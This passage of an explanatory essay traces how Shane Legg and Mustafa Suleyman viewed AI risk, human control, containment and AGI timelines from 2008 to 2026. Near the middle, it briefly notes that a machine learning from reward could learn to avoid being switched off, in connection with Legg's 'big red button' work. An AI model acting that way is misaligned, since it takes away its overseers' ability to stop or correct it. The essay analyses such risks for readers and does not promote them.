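Kruel also asked how much money it would take to reduce the risks from AI. Legg said "much more" than people were then spending, but he thought money alone was unlikely to help much and might make things worse. He thought the biggest obstacle was cultural. He said the serious study of AGI risk would remain fringe until people took seriously the idea of human-level AI within their lifetimes. Yudkowsky had raised a similar concern about money in 2006, when he warned that too much funding would fill an unprepared field with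 false solutions.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had a similar impression of the culture. In an interview with the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011), he said that the AI developers he had talked to were not necessarily aware of the problem of Friendly AI. Legg and Tallinn were both relying on their own conversations, so their agreement is weak evidence about the whole field. If they were right, a respected laboratory that took safety seriously might change more minds than a larger grant to an outside group, though Legg did not draw that conclusion in his answers to Kruel.

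### The moment to switch

Legg's plan works only if somebody notices when progress has become serious. When Kruel asked for a milestone, Legg suggested a machine that could learn a very wide range of games from raw sensory input and transfer its understanding between them. At that point, he said, "we'll be getting close". He did not say how many games or how much transfer would be enough.

Other specialists had the same difficulty. Goertzel and Pitt described a workshop where a dozen AGI experts tried to devise tests for partial progress towards human-level AI but reached no definite conclusion. They also found it hard to say exactly where an ordinary AI program ends and a "proto-AGI" begins. If abilities improve gradually, a team may never see a clear reason to change its priorities this month rather than next. It would need to set a threshold in advance that is less vague than "serious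 progress".

A team that recognised the moment would still need enough time to act. Hibbard expected years or even decades between human-level AI and an explosive rise in intelligence, because minds have to learn by interacting with the world. Legg told Kruel that nobody knew how fast that rise would be. The Halloween scenario that Wood reported suggests another problem, because a group with promising results gets its supercomputer just when Legg's plan calls for work on safety. If Yudkowsky was right that safety has to shape the whole design, the team might have to start again while its competitors carried on.

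One commenter on Yudkowsky's 2008 essay accepted that there was a race but argued that a careful group should keep studying friendliness for as long as it could without losing, and only then build at full speed. This would give safety researchers more time, but the group would have to know how far its competitors had got.

The parent organisation would also need authority over the winning team. It could withdraw its money, but a team with a promising design could probably find another investor. It would have no authority over teams it had never funded. Each new project could also make the others hurry. Another commenter in 2008 accepted that a group might be right to cut some precautions to beat a more reckless rival, but warned that people apply this argument in a biased way. Several laboratories could each believe that they were the careful one and use the others as a reason to go faster.

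DeepMind only partly resembled Legg's plan. It developed ideas about safety alongside its other work, but it was one company doing its own research rather than a fund that backed independent teams and dropped the slow ones. Google was closer to the parent organisation in the blog post while it kept DeepMind and Google Brain separate, but it later merged them. The plan also depended on somebody being able and willing to slow the most promising work for the sake of safety, and once Google owned DeepMind, that decision was ultimately up to Google.

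## Suleyman's view of AI as a tool under human control, 2015 to 2016

After the sale to Google, DeepMind's founders had to explain AI risk to a much larger audience than Legg's blog had. In talks in 2015 and 2016, Suleyman described AI as a tool whose abilities people would limit, and he argued that fear of extinction was distracting from more pressing ethical problems. He rejected Legg's position on some points, but the two men also signed joint statements in these years.

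### The joint essay and the open letter

For 2015, Edge asked its contributors what they thought about machines that think. In *General Purpose Learning Machines*, Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman (2015) answered that everybody should take the safety and ethics of AI "very seriously", and that its benefits would depend on people applying it with care. They rejected predictions that human-level AI was just around the corner. They partly attributed the media's doomsday images to Hollywood, and wrote that the reality was "not so extreme". They expected the remaining technical problems to take a generation of talented researchers to solve, giving the field some time to deal with "many subtle safety and ethical questions".

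In the essay, all three men say that safety matters, but they do not commit to any particular research, spending or limit on their work. They do not mention extinction or superintelligence, although Legg had written about both. In his thesis, Legg had wanted people to start early because ethics tends to lag behind technology, whereas the essay presents a long wait as reassuring. The wait helps only if somebody uses it, and the founders did not say who should.

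In January 2015 they also signed an open letter on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a charity that works on large-scale risks from technology. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, lists Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom among more than 70 early signatories. *AI Magazine* printed the letter that December as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dietterich and colleagues, 2015), with Legg and Suleyman among its ten named authors. The letter called research on making AI robust and beneficial important and timely, and said that it could begin at once. Suleyman therefore supported safety research in the same year that he called existential risk a distraction. His signature is not evidence that he feared extinction, since Yann LeCun of Facebook, a well-known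 sceptic on that point, also signed.

### The London talk of June 2015

Suleyman gave his best-known talk in London on 5 June 2015, at an event organised by the investment firm Playfair Capital. Housley (2015), who was one of the speakers, announced the event beforehand in *Machine Intelligence 2015 hosted by Playfair Capital at Bloomberg*. Somebody from an existential-risk centre was also due to speak. Business Insider India's *Google* (2015) calls it "Bloomberg's AI2015 conference", probably a loose name for the same event.

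The fullest account appeared in the *Wall Street Journal* the following Monday. Mizroch (2015) quoted Suleyman at length in *Google on Artificial-Intelligence Panic*. Business Insider India took its longest quotation from that report, so the two reports are not independent evidence that he said those words, though Business Insider India added details of the slides.

Suleyman complained that stories about the Terminator and mad scientists had come to dominate discussion of AI. He remarked that people used to say how terrible it was that AI had failed, and now they said how terrible it was that AI had succeeded. Both reports print this joke as his own, but Hassabis and colleagues had credited it to Peter Norvig of Google in the Edge essay.

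Suleyman compared AI to washing machines and tractors, describing it as a "hugely powerful tool" under human control and direction, "whose capabilities we limit". He told the audience that DeepMind was building AI to empower humanity, and that existential risk had become "a real distraction from the core ethics and safety issues". According to Mizroch, he also thought the hype obscured what AI could do about food shortages, global warming and income inequality. Business Insider India reported that he spent several minutes on slides of impending natural disasters, which he considered more urgent. He was therefore defending AI's benefits as well as asking for attention to other risks. This does not make him wrong, but he had a commercial reason to do so as the executive in charge of applying DeepMind's technology.

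Mizroch opens by reporting that Google's researchers think anyone who talks about AI destroying humanity is being "preposterous". But he quotes only one full sentence in which Suleyman uses the word, and there Suleyman applies it to spending time now on consciousness and robot rights. Suleyman may have used the word more than once in the talk, but the quotation supports only the narrower criticism.

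In other accounts of the talk, Suleyman makes two points that do not appear in these two reports. He argues that engineers know how hard it is to get any input into an AI system, so nobody should expect a superintelligence that gathers knowledge and directs itself. He also says that if people fear losing control, they should slow down, as with nuclear weapons and genetic engineering.

Later summaries usually drop the condition, which makes Suleyman sound more certain than he was. He would not have needed a plan for slowing down if he had been sure that AI would stay as manageable as a tractor. The comparison with nuclear weapons also implies a different kind of control, since governments needed treaties and inspections to limit nuclear arsenals, while a farmer can stop a tractor alone.

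### The ethics talks of 2016

Suleyman said more in 2016 about the problems he wanted people to discuss. In July he spoke at AI Now, a workshop at New York University that the White House co-hosted on the near-term social and economic effects of AI. Inverse's *A.I. Policy Is Lagging Way Behind in America* reports that he talked about software that could help doctors diagnose disease and give them more time to plan treatment. DeepMind was then working with Moorfields Eye Hospital in London on a million eye scans. According to GeekWire, Suleyman said an independent panel reviewed the company's health work in Britain, where privacy rules were stricter than in the United States. DeepMind had also set up forums where patients and clinicians could advise it. He was describing control by outsiders and by law, in addition to the technical limits he had stressed in London.

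Another panellist, the Harvard data-privacy researcher Latanya Sweeney, gave an example of what could go wrong. A reporter had searched for her name on Google and found an advertisement offering arrest records, although Sweeney had never been arrested. She ran a study and found that such advertisements were significantly more likely to appear with names associated with Black people. According to Inverse, Google's system favoured advertisements that people clicked on, and people clicked on these more often when the name sounded Black, so the system learned to show them more often with such names. Sweeney had asked Google to fix the problem, but GeekWire quotes her as saying that the company "chose not to do so."

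On 10 October Suleyman spoke at an O'Reilly Media technology conference in San Francisco. Vanian (2016), in *Google Artificial Intelligence Guru Says A.I. Won’t Kill Jobs*, reports that he said Google always kept "a human in the loop" and that people remained "the ultimate controller" of its systems. Suleyman said that Google had developed techniques for deploying AI safely, but Vanian noted that he did not explain them. Without details, nobody could tell whether the techniques would still work on a more capable system. A person can easily check a suggested setting for a data centre's cooling, one of the uses Suleyman mentioned, but might not be able to judge a long plan or thousands of decisions a second.

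He also told the San Francisco audience that AI was still many decades away from replacing workers on a large scale, but he thought people "should definitely pay attention to" the issue. Since he thought a problem decades away could deserve attention now, his complaint about existential risk must have rested on something besides how far off it was, such as how much of the debate it took up or how unlikely he thought it was.

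Suleyman made his clearest statement on ethics on 5 December 2016 at TechCrunch Disrupt, a technology conference in London. Brown, in *DeepMind's Mustafa Suleyman*, quotes him as saying that people are "destined to project our biases and our judgments" into technical systems. He said that designers who did not think consciously about how they built a system would put their prejudices into it. He discussed a report by the news organisation ProPublica on racial bias in AI, and argued that designers who worked openly could build systems with fewer of society's prejudices. He hoped that the Partnership on AI, a new body founded by five large technology companies, would help. Android Authority's *DeepMind CEO* (2016), which gives him the wrong job title, also reports the warning about bias, along with his view that general AI might be 20 years off and that people's visions of the future bore little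 resemblance to the systems DeepMind was building.

The warning about bias is hard to reconcile with the comparison to tractors. A tractor does not pick up its driver's prejudices. If designers can introduce a bias without knowing it, they do not fully control what they have built. In Sweeney's example, the system learned from clicks to show advertisements for arrest records with Black people's names, and nobody at Google needed to decide that it should. Suleyman could fairly have answered that people were able to find and correct the fault. The example supports that answer, but it also suggests that a company may be able to correct a tool and choose not to.

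### Present harms and future machines

The case for Suleyman's priorities was strong in 2015 because biased software was already affecting people, so it didn't rest on assumptions about future technology. GeekWire mentions studies of a program that gave Black defendants harsher risk assessments for sentencing, and of online searches that showed more advertisements for high-paying jobs to men. Few people at Google worked on such problems. Suleyman told Mizroch that the company was building a team of academics, lawyers and other experts to deal with ethics, but that only three or four people were focused on it. DeepMind alone employed about 140 researchers.

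No AI system of the time could have acted as people feared. A commentary in Fortune (2016) said the technology worked well only on narrow, repetitive tasks for which it had many training examples. DeepMind's most famous program had learned to play Atari video games. DeepMind used the same method for every game but trained a separate network on each, so a program that had mastered one game had to start again on another. Mizroch was wrong to write that it carried knowledge from one game to the next. The program also could not plan to take over anything. A regulator with limited time in 2015 had good reason to spend it on sentencing software.

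The claim that concern about extinction was a distraction requires evidence that it drew attention away from near-term problems, and none of the reports of Suleyman's talk includes any. Sweeney's dispute with Google suggests a different obstacle, since by her account the company knew about the problem and left it alone. Google could also have hired more than three or four people for its ethics team, regardless of newspaper stories about the Terminator. The White House devoted a workshop to near-term effects while the argument about superintelligence continued. Suleyman's complaint was more plausible as a description of press coverage, because Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and Elon Musk had all recently attracted a great deal of it by voicing fears about AI.

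His argument was weakest where he generalized from the machines of 2015 to all machines. People who feared superintelligence were worried about systems that did not yet exist. The Financial Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2016) quotes Bostrom comparing humanity before an intelligence explosion to "small children playing with a bomb". The limits of existing programs do not refute his warning. Neither does the remark about how hard it is to get input into a system, because engineers were being paid to make it easier.

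In *DeepMind’s work in 2016*, a review of the company's year, Hassabis, Suleyman and Legg (2017) wrote that they needed general-purpose systems able to develop "their own understanding of a problem from scratch". They were trying to remove the limits that made their existing programs so easy to control. They wrote that they were still "a long way" from anything people would call intelligence, but they also reported that their program AlphaGo had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol, which many experts said happened a decade early. Experts could easily also misjudge how long AI would remain a simple tool.

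This objection shows that Suleyman's reassurance had weak support, but it doesn't prove Bostrom right, because future systems might be controllable for reasons that nobody could have demonstrated in 2015.

Some of Suleyman's colleagues were already working on control as an unsolved problem. NZEdge reports that Legg's safety work at DeepMind included a "big red button" for turning off machines that behave in ways people do not want. An off switch is harder to design for a machine that learns from reward than for a tractor, because interruptions may reduce the machine's reward, and it could then learn to avoid them.

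### Suleyman and Legg compared

| Question | Legg, 2008 to 2011 | Suleyman, 2015 to 2016 | How the two views relate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will developers limit what AI can do? | Somebody will "for sure" build a much more powerful machine after the first success. | People will limit AI's capabilities, as they do with other tools. | They contradict each other. |
| Will people stay in control? | A superintelligent machine could come close to absolute power. | People will control and direct AI. | They contradict each other only if Suleyman meant superintelligence too. |
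| Does extinction deserve attention now? | Yes, even if the probability is small. | It has become a distraction. | They disagree about priorities, but they spoke in different years. |
| Would people slow down if they were afraid? | Companies and governments might panic and race. | They should slow down. | Legg made a prediction and Suleyman a recommendation. |
| How do human failings matter? | Power "amplifies intention". | Designers pass their biases on to their systems. | The views are compatible, though the scale differs. |

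The sharpest conflict is over who "we" refers to in Suleyman's phrase "whose capabilities we limit". If he meant DeepMind, the company could limit its own systems, but Legg's worry was about everybody else. In the Halloween scenario, one group's restraint does little to stop the others. If Suleyman meant humanity, he needed a way for rival companies and governments to agree on limits and enforce them. His reported comparison with nuclear weapons suggests such an agreement, but he did not describe one in the quoted parts of the talk.

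Suleyman's remarks on human control seem to combine a prediction with an aim. His statement that AI "is going to be" a tool under control sounds like a prediction, and it covers more than the programs of 2015. In the same passage he stated an aim, saying that DeepMind was building AI to empower people. Legg had also hoped to build a powerful AGI that would make the world better, but he feared that developers with good aims could still fail to control the result. The washing machine comparison does not address that fear.

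The four years between the two statements explain part of the disagreement about extinction. Legg told Kruel in 2011 that awareness of the risk was too low. By June 2015 the subject was in the newspapers, so someone could consistently have thought it received too little attention in 2011 and too much in 2015. Legg also called AI the "number 1 risk" in answer to a question about threats of human extinction, so he was not ranking it above biased software or unemployment. But the two men still disagreed, because Suleyman contrasted existential risk with "core" safety, whereas Legg saw it as the main reason to work on safety at all.

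Legg and Suleyman agreed most about human failings. Legg cited the long argument over racial and gender equality as an example of how slowly ethics advances, and in 2016 Suleyman warned that designers could build the same prejudices into software. Both men thought a machine could do harm without being malicious. A biased designer might unintentionally build software that treats a job applicant unfairly, and a badly prepared AGI team might unintentionally build a system that kills everyone.

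Some of the remaining difference may come from their roles, since Suleyman presented his view of existential risk as "our perspective". That phrase is hard to reconcile with Legg's record, unless Legg had changed his mind or Suleyman was giving a company line that Legg did not fully share. Legg's later account favours the second explanation. He told TIME that he often talked to job applicants about how soon AGI might arrive and the risks it could pose, partly to see how they reacted, and that many found the subject "completely bonkers".

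## When human-level AI would arrive

Legg has been forecasting the arrival of AGI since 1999, and his central estimate has stayed between 2025 and 2028. Suleyman said in 2016 that general AI was decades away, but in February 2026 he predicted human-level performance on most professional tasks by 2027. These dates are hard to compare because "human-level" has meant different things at different times.

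### The forecast of December 2009

In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg began with computing power, plotting the speed of the world's fastest computers over 50 years on LINPACK, a test that times how quickly a machine solves a large set of equations. He predicted that speeds would keep growing at roughly the same pace, reaching about 10^18 operations per second by 2020, and would pass 10^20 before 2030 even if growth slowed after 2020. He concluded that computing power was unlikely to hold up AGI any longer. In his view, researchers still lacked the right algorithms, and faster machines would help them search for these.

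Legg looked for clues in the brain, which seemed to learn from reward by a form of temporal difference learning. In this method, a learner keeps correcting its forecast of future reward as new information comes in. As in his London talk, he relied on experts who were confident they would understand this system within ten years.

Legg found it difficult to say how much real progress neuroscientists were making on the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and he doubted that their work would help AGI designers for at least five years. He guessed that machine learning would fill the gap, and that within ten years deep belief networks and similar methods would produce models powerful enough "to essentially fill the role of cortex within an AGI".

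Legg thought human-level AI was most likely to arrive in about 2025. His mean estimate, which weights each year by its probability, was 2028 because he also gave the 2030s a fair chance. He put a 90% probability on arrival between 2018 and 2036, and added that sceptics would deny AGI had happened when it did.

These dates were Legg's judgement after looking at the evidence, not a calculation from it. He thought the main algorithms might exist by about 2019, but he did not explain why assembling them into an AGI should take another six years. Other people summarised his dates loosely almost at once. Al Fin (2009), in *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI*, reported the whole range but put "2025!" in the headline. He also wrote that Legg expected computers capable of 10^18 operations per second to be commonplace by 2020, although Legg's graph showed only the fastest machines.

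### Shulman's objection

Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, challenged the 90% range in the comments. He doubted that estimates from other people with similar ability and knowledge would fall within a range as narrow as Legg's. If equally well-informed people disagree widely, most of them must be wrong, and none of them can assume they are the exception without a good reason. Shulman therefore wanted Legg to explain why the others had reached different conclusions.

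Legg answered that he knew of few people who followed theoretical neuroscience, cared about its use in AGI design and also thought about the growth of computing power. The very few he had asked gave roughly similar estimates, though he conceded that he had probably picked a biased sample. Shulman then named Josh Tenenbaum of MIT, an expert in both AI and neuroscience who disagreed very strongly. "Let's hope that he's right," Legg replied. He thought Tenenbaum's field, cognitive science, was too speculative to help much with AGI, but admitted that he had not had much exposure to it.

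Another commenter had read a fair number of neuroscience papers without finding anything distinctly useful for AGI. Legg replied that each discovery about the brain was a hint about which designs could work, and that as hints accumulated, the space known to contain a working design "contracts exponentially". This is a reason to expect progress, but it does not show when human-level AI would arrive, because the number of possible designs is unknown. Ten hints that each halved the search space would leave about a thousandth of it, which could still take centuries to explore.

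Shulman had the stronger argument. Legg had reason to trust his own view over that of someone who knew nothing about neuroscience, but not enough reason to be 90% sure of an 18-year range. Later research also casts doubt on the value of expertise in predicting AI. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, examined 95 predictions of when AI would arrive and found that the experts contradicted one another considerably, and that their predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from old predictions that had already failed.

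The most common prediction in their collection placed AI 15 to 25 years ahead, and in December 2009 both 2025 and 2028 fell within that range. However, Legg kept roughly the same date over the years rather than always placing AGI 20 years in the future.

### Two forecasts from 2011

In June 2011 Kruel asked Legg by what years he saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level machine intelligence, assuming that no global catastrophe halted progress. Legg answered 2018, 2028 and 2050. On 31 December he wrote on his blog that he was leaving his forecast unchanged, as a log-normal distribution with a mean of 2028 and a mode, or most likely year, of 2025, provided that nothing like a nuclear war happened. The two forecasts differ because 2028 is the median of the first and the mean of the second.

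A log-normal distribution is a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of late dates. It suits waiting times, which cannot be negative but can be very long. Two numbers, μ and σ, determine the whole curve, and σ sets its width:

mode = e^(μ − σ²)

median = e^μ

mean = e^(μ + σ²/2)

Counting from the start of 2012, Legg's mode was 13 years away and his mean was 16. The mean of a log-normal distribution divided by its mode is e^(3σ²/2), so a ratio of 16/13 gives a σ of about 0.37. The median is then 14.9 years away, at the very end of 2026. The 10% point is 9.3 years away, in 2021, and the 90% point is 24 years away, in 2036.

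The mean of a log-normal distribution is always later than the median, so "a mean of 2028" is not the same as "a 50% chance by 2028". The medians of Legg's interview forecast and his December curve differ by only about a year, but the tails differ much more. He told Kruel there was a 10% chance that human-level AI would arrive after 2050, while the December curve makes that chance less than 1%. A log-normal curve that roughly fits the interview would have a σ of about 0.7, a mode near 2022 and a mean near 2032.

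Legg's interview forecast seems to be the exception. A log-normal curve with a mode of 2025 and a mean of 2028, counted from the start of 2010, puts the likeliest 90% of outcomes between about 2018 and 2037, which almost matches the range he published in 2009. He may have been more cautious when asked directly for a 90% date, but he did not explain the difference. When he restated his forecast to TIME in 2023, he repeated the interview's 50% chance by 2028.

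### What other people expected

Legg's dates were early even among people who took the subject seriously. According to AI Impacts, the 20 experts in Kruel's series who gave full numerical answers had median dates seven years later than Legg's for both a 10% and a 50% chance, and 20 years later for a 90% chance.

AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* describes a similar poll of 21 people at a 2009 conference on AGI. They estimated when a machine could pass a Turing test, which requires it to be mistaken for a human in conversation. When the researchers asked them to imagine an extra $100 billion in funding, their estimates changed by only a few years.

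| Forecast | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg, June 2011 | 2018 | 2028 | 2050 |
| Legg, December 2011 (calculated from his mode and mean) | 2021 | 2027 | 2036 |
| Kruel's experts (medians) | 2025 | 2035 | 2070 |
| AGI-09 attendees, for a Turing test (medians) | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |

Some others agreed with Legg. AI Impacts (2018) reports that nearly half of 60 participants at the 2011 AGI conference expected AGI before 2030. But people who attend such conferences are probably more optimistic than other AI researchers, so their agreement is a weak answer to Shulman.

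Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, were two of the best-known doubters. Legg told TIME that both had thought he was "pretty crazy". In 2023 they predicted human-level AI within five to 20 years, or between 2028 and 2043. Their change of mind is better evidence for Legg's view than the conference polls, because they had first disagreed with him.

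### How Legg's technical predictions turned out

The dates for several of Legg's smaller predictions have passed. One reader recorded Legg's forecast of 10^18 operations per second on a website that tracks whether predictions come true. The forecast narrowly failed, as the fastest machine in November 2020 on the Top500 list, which ranks supercomputers by their LINPACK results, was Japan's Fugaku, at 4.4 × 10^17. The American machine Frontier passed 10^18 in 2022.

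The desktop forecast in the Halloween scenario, 10^15 operations per second by the early 2020s, was less accurate. In 2009 a PC with two high-end graphics cards could perform about 10^13. Two of Nvidia's best consumer cards from 2022 had a combined peak of about 1.7 × 10^14 at the same numerical precision, a sixth of his forecast.

Legg's forecast of 10^20 operations per second before 2030 also looks too high for conventional supercomputers, since the fastest one in November 2025 ran at about 1.8 × 10^18 on the LINPACK benchmark. But neural networks can use much less precise arithmetic than LINPACK requires. By 2024 companies had built clusters of 100,000 AI chips, each with a peak of about 10^15 low-precision operations per second, for a combined peak of about the 10^20 he forecast.

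Legg also correctly anticipated the kind of hardware AI would use. In 2009, a commenter objected that the brain runs on 30 watts, so something must be wrong with how engineers were building computers. Legg replied that a processor's energy use rises with the square of its frequency. By that rule, a chip with 100 times as many cores running at a tenth of the speed does ten times as much work for the same energy. Graphics processors were moving in that direction, and AI developers now train most large models on chips of this kind.

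Legg was less accurate in predicting that computing power would stop being an obstacle. AI companies still compete to buy as much of it as they can. Bloomberg (2025) described 2025 as a year of "mega-deals" in which they invested billions in data centres. More computing power turned out to make existing algorithms much more capable, as well as helping researchers find new ones.

Legg's predictions about the brain had mixed results. He expected researchers to settle within about a year which version of temporal difference learning the brain uses, but in 2020 researchers at DeepMind and Harvard were still revising the basic picture. They found evidence that cells releasing dopamine, a chemical involved in reward, represent a range of possible rewards and not just the average.

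Legg was right that machine learning would advance before neuroscientists could explain the cortex. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, a type of neural network they had designed for translation, and developers have since used it to process text, images and sound. By 2019 transformers could write fluent paragraphs. Legg predicted the pace of progress better than the methods behind it, since most of the methods he had named, including deep belief networks, had faded by then.

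In December 2011 Legg added a more precise prediction. He expected an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years. It would have basic vision, sound processing, movement control and language, nearly all learned rather than programmed in, and it would solve simple problems, including new ones. By the end of 2019 researchers had built systems that learned these abilities separately, but no well-known system combined them all.

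The closest match was DeepMind's Gato, a single neural network released in May 2022 and trained on 604 tasks. It could play Atari games, caption images, hold a simple conversation and stack blocks with a robot arm, all with the same settings. Gato did not process sound, and it learned mainly from examples of other systems performing the tasks. Even if Gato counts, Legg's prediction was about two and a half years too early. A determined team could perhaps have built something similar in 2019, so the delay may reflect what researchers chose to build as much as what they could build.

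Legg's milestone from 2011, the transfer of understanding across many games, took longer. Gato played many games, but its other training helped it little with an Atari game it had not seen. In 2024 DeepMind introduced SIMA, an agent that plays three-dimensional video games by looking at the screen and using a keyboard and mouse. On average, versions trained on all but one of the games did nearly as well on the missing game as versions trained only on that game. The tasks were short, such as climbing a ladder or opening a map. Kruel had asked for a milestone that would put human-level AI within five years. If SIMA's modest transfer met Legg's milestone, the five years end in 2029. Legg had not committed to five years, so he would not clearly be wrong if human-level AI had not arrived by then.

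### What Legg meant by AGI

Legg did not define "roughly human level" in his 2009 post, and Kruel did not define human-level machine intelligence when he questioned Legg in 2011. Kruel was more specific with later interviewees, asking them about AI roughly as good as humans, or better, "perhaps unevenly", at science, mathematics, engineering and programming.

The formula for intelligence that Legg published with Hutter in 2007 could not be used to determine when AI had reached human level. It gives simpler environments more weight, so one whose shortest description is 10 bits long counts 1,024 times as much as one that needs 20 bits. No program can find the shortest description of every environment, so nobody can calculate an agent's exact score. The formula defines what it means for one agent to be more intelligent than another, but it has no threshold for human-level intelligence and cannot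 be used to forecast the year AI would reach it.

In November 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris, Legg and six colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Levels of AGI*, which rates AI systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they can handle. An "Emerging" AGI is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. A "Competent" AGI performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. The higher levels require a system to match the top 10% of skilled adults, match the top 1%, and outperform everyone, respectively. The tasks include learning new skills but do not have to include physical work.

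The paper classed ChatGPT and similar systems of 2023 as Emerging AGI and said that nobody had yet built Competent AGI. It said the Competent level probably came closest to what many people had previously meant by AGI. A developer could therefore truthfully say that AGI did or did not exist in 2023, depending on which level they meant.

Legg used a different scale in a December 2025 interview with the broadcaster Hannah Fry. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, he defined minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, and full AGI as one that can achieve everything the human mind can, including new scientific theories and symphonies. He gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years after it.

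He also proposed a test in which the system would first have to pass a comprehensive set of typical human tasks. Teams of people with access to every detail of the system would then spend months looking for a weakness, and would have to fail to find one. This standard is lower than Competent AGI in requiring only an ordinary person's ability, but higher in requiring success at all the typical tasks, not just most of them.

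### Whether the target became easier

Legg's forecast has hardly changed if "roughly human level" in 2009 meant an ordinary person's abilities, but it has slipped if it meant everything that people can do, because minimal AGI in 2028 would put full AGI between 2031 and 2034. The word "roughly" favours the first reading. So does his warning that sceptics would deny AGI had happened, since that would be hard to deny if a machine were producing new theories and symphonies. He gave no definition at the time, so this evidence is suggestive at best. Legg may not have relaxed his standard, but he attached the old date to minimal AGI, the lowest of his three levels, and "AGI by 2028" should be quoted with that qualification.

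The forecast should also not be treated as unchanged because a forecaster who waits 14 years without seeing AGI should normally move the median later, now that the early dates have been ruled out. Legg's curve from December 2011 put 43% of the probability before 2026. Ruling out those years moves its median to the middle of 2030. The same calculation for his answers to Kruel gives a median of about 2036.

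To keep 2028 at 50%, Legg therefore needed either an easier definition of human-level AI or evidence of faster progress, and there was plenty of such evidence. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* describes a 2022 survey in which published AI researchers predicted that AI would not write simple Python programs until about 2027. AI could arguably do so within a year. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the researchers' median date for AI that beats people at every task moved 13 years earlier. Legg had expected faster progress than most of them, so this should have surprised him less, but it still gave him a reason to keep his date that did not depend on the definition.

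Part of the gap between Legg and other forecasters also comes from different definitions. In February 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave AGI a 25% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, but their definition included robotics skills that minimal AGI does not need. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance by 2047 of AI that could do every task better or more cheaply than people. They gave only a 20% chance by 2079 of AI that could take over every occupation, though an occupation is largely a collection of tasks. Because a change of wording can move forecasts by decades, the five-year difference between Legg and Metaculus is not strong evidence that they disagree.

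By December 2026 the best AI systems are far better than most people at mathematics and programming. This is not enough for minimal AGI, because Legg's test is for weaknesses. A system that could prove difficult theorems would still fail if it could not learn the routine of a new office over a few weeks, as ordinary employees do all the time. Google DeepMind itself treats AGI as still to come. The company described AGI as close when it launched its institute in September, according to *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026).

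In 2026, Hassabis gave a similar date to Legg's. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he expected AGI in two to three years, which means 2028 or 2029. He defined it as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities and proposed an "Einstein Test" for it. If that means a test of scientific genius, Hassabis's AGI is closer to Legg's full AGI, and he expected it several years sooner than Legg did.

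### Suleyman's dates

In 2016, Suleyman estimated that the large-scale replacement of workers was decades away and that general AI was 20 years or more away. These estimates were too vague to score. Android Authority quotes him explaining that a date so far off was one "we can't really measure". He seems to have meant only that general AI was too far off to forecast, though 20 years, taken literally, would mean 2036, the last year of Legg's 90% range. He also suggested that the risks Google's AI ethics board had originally been set up to consider were decades away.

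Legg put his name to similar language in the January 2017 review by Hassabis and colleagues, which described real intelligence as still distant. That description is consistent with Legg's estimate of a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028, then 11 years away, but readers could not have guessed from it that one of the three founders expected human-level AI so soon.

By 2026 Suleyman was predicting much earlier dates. He told the *Financial Times* in February that AI would reach human-level performance on "most, if not all, professional tasks". The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO* quotes him as saying that within 12 to 18 months AI would fully automate most of the tasks that lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff do at a computer. That puts the deadline between February and August 2027.

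Suleyman's forecast is bolder than Legg's. Legg gave even odds by 2028 for an AI that can do what ordinary people typically do, whereas Suleyman gave an earlier date for AI that can do professional work, and stated no probability. His target resembles the Competent level in Legg's 2023 paper, though it covers only work at a computer. It is easier to reach than minimal AGI in one respect, because an AI could automate most professional tasks and still have weaknesses that would make it fail Legg's test.

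Suleyman also had a commercial reason to be optimistic, since Microsoft sells Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. 80,000 Hours says AI company leaders in general have a similar incentive because they want to attract investment, but adds that they know the next generation of systems best and have been among the most accurate about recent progress.

Some coverage turned Suleyman's forecast about tasks into one about jobs. Fortune (2026) wrote that law and business graduates had 18 months until they were out of luck. In June Suleyman said that AI would not take over white-collar jobs in that time but would automate mundane tasks. Okemwa (2026), in *Microsoft AI CEO says AI will take over mundane tasks*, treated this as a reversal. Suleyman had said "tasks" in February, so he was entitled to correct the claim about jobs. But he did partly retreat, because "mundane tasks" covers much less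 than "most, if not all, professional tasks".

Suleyman did not become more cautious about AI in general. An interview published the same month was headlined *Microsoft's AI chief says superintelligence is near, but won't take your job*. A fair test of his February forecast would be whether AI can do most of an accountant's computer work from start to finish by August 2027. Employment would be a less reliable test, because accountants could keep their jobs even if AI can do this work, or lose them for other reasons if it can't.

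## Whether AI could escape human control, and how Suleyman's answer changed

In June 2015 Suleyman treated fear of losing control to AI as a distraction from real ethical problems. In September 2026 he wrote that controlling a machine that believes it has rights "may well be impossible". Most of the change came after 2023. He held throughout that AI should stay limited and subordinate to people.

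### The case for containment, 2023

Suleyman was running Inflection AI when he published *The Coming Wave*, written with Michael Bhaskar, in September 2023. The book covers synthetic biology as well as AI. Its main proposal is containment, which means keeping powerful technologies under meaningful human control, including the ability to shut them down.

Suleyman argued from history that useful technologies nearly always get cheaper and spread, and that their inventors cannot foresee how people will use them. He thought new technologies would be even harder to contain because they improve quickly, serve many purposes, let small groups do great damage and can increasingly act on their own. National rivalry, profit and researchers' ambition all drive development. Nuclear weapons were his best example of a technology governments had partly contained, and he found even that record alarming. He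 concluded that containment looked impossible but was still necessary. He proposed a very large programme of safety research, outside audits, licences, treaties, and the use of choke points such as the supply of advanced chips to gain time.

In 2015 Suleyman had compared AI to tractors and described human control as a normal feature of technology, but he now said people had rarely managed such control.

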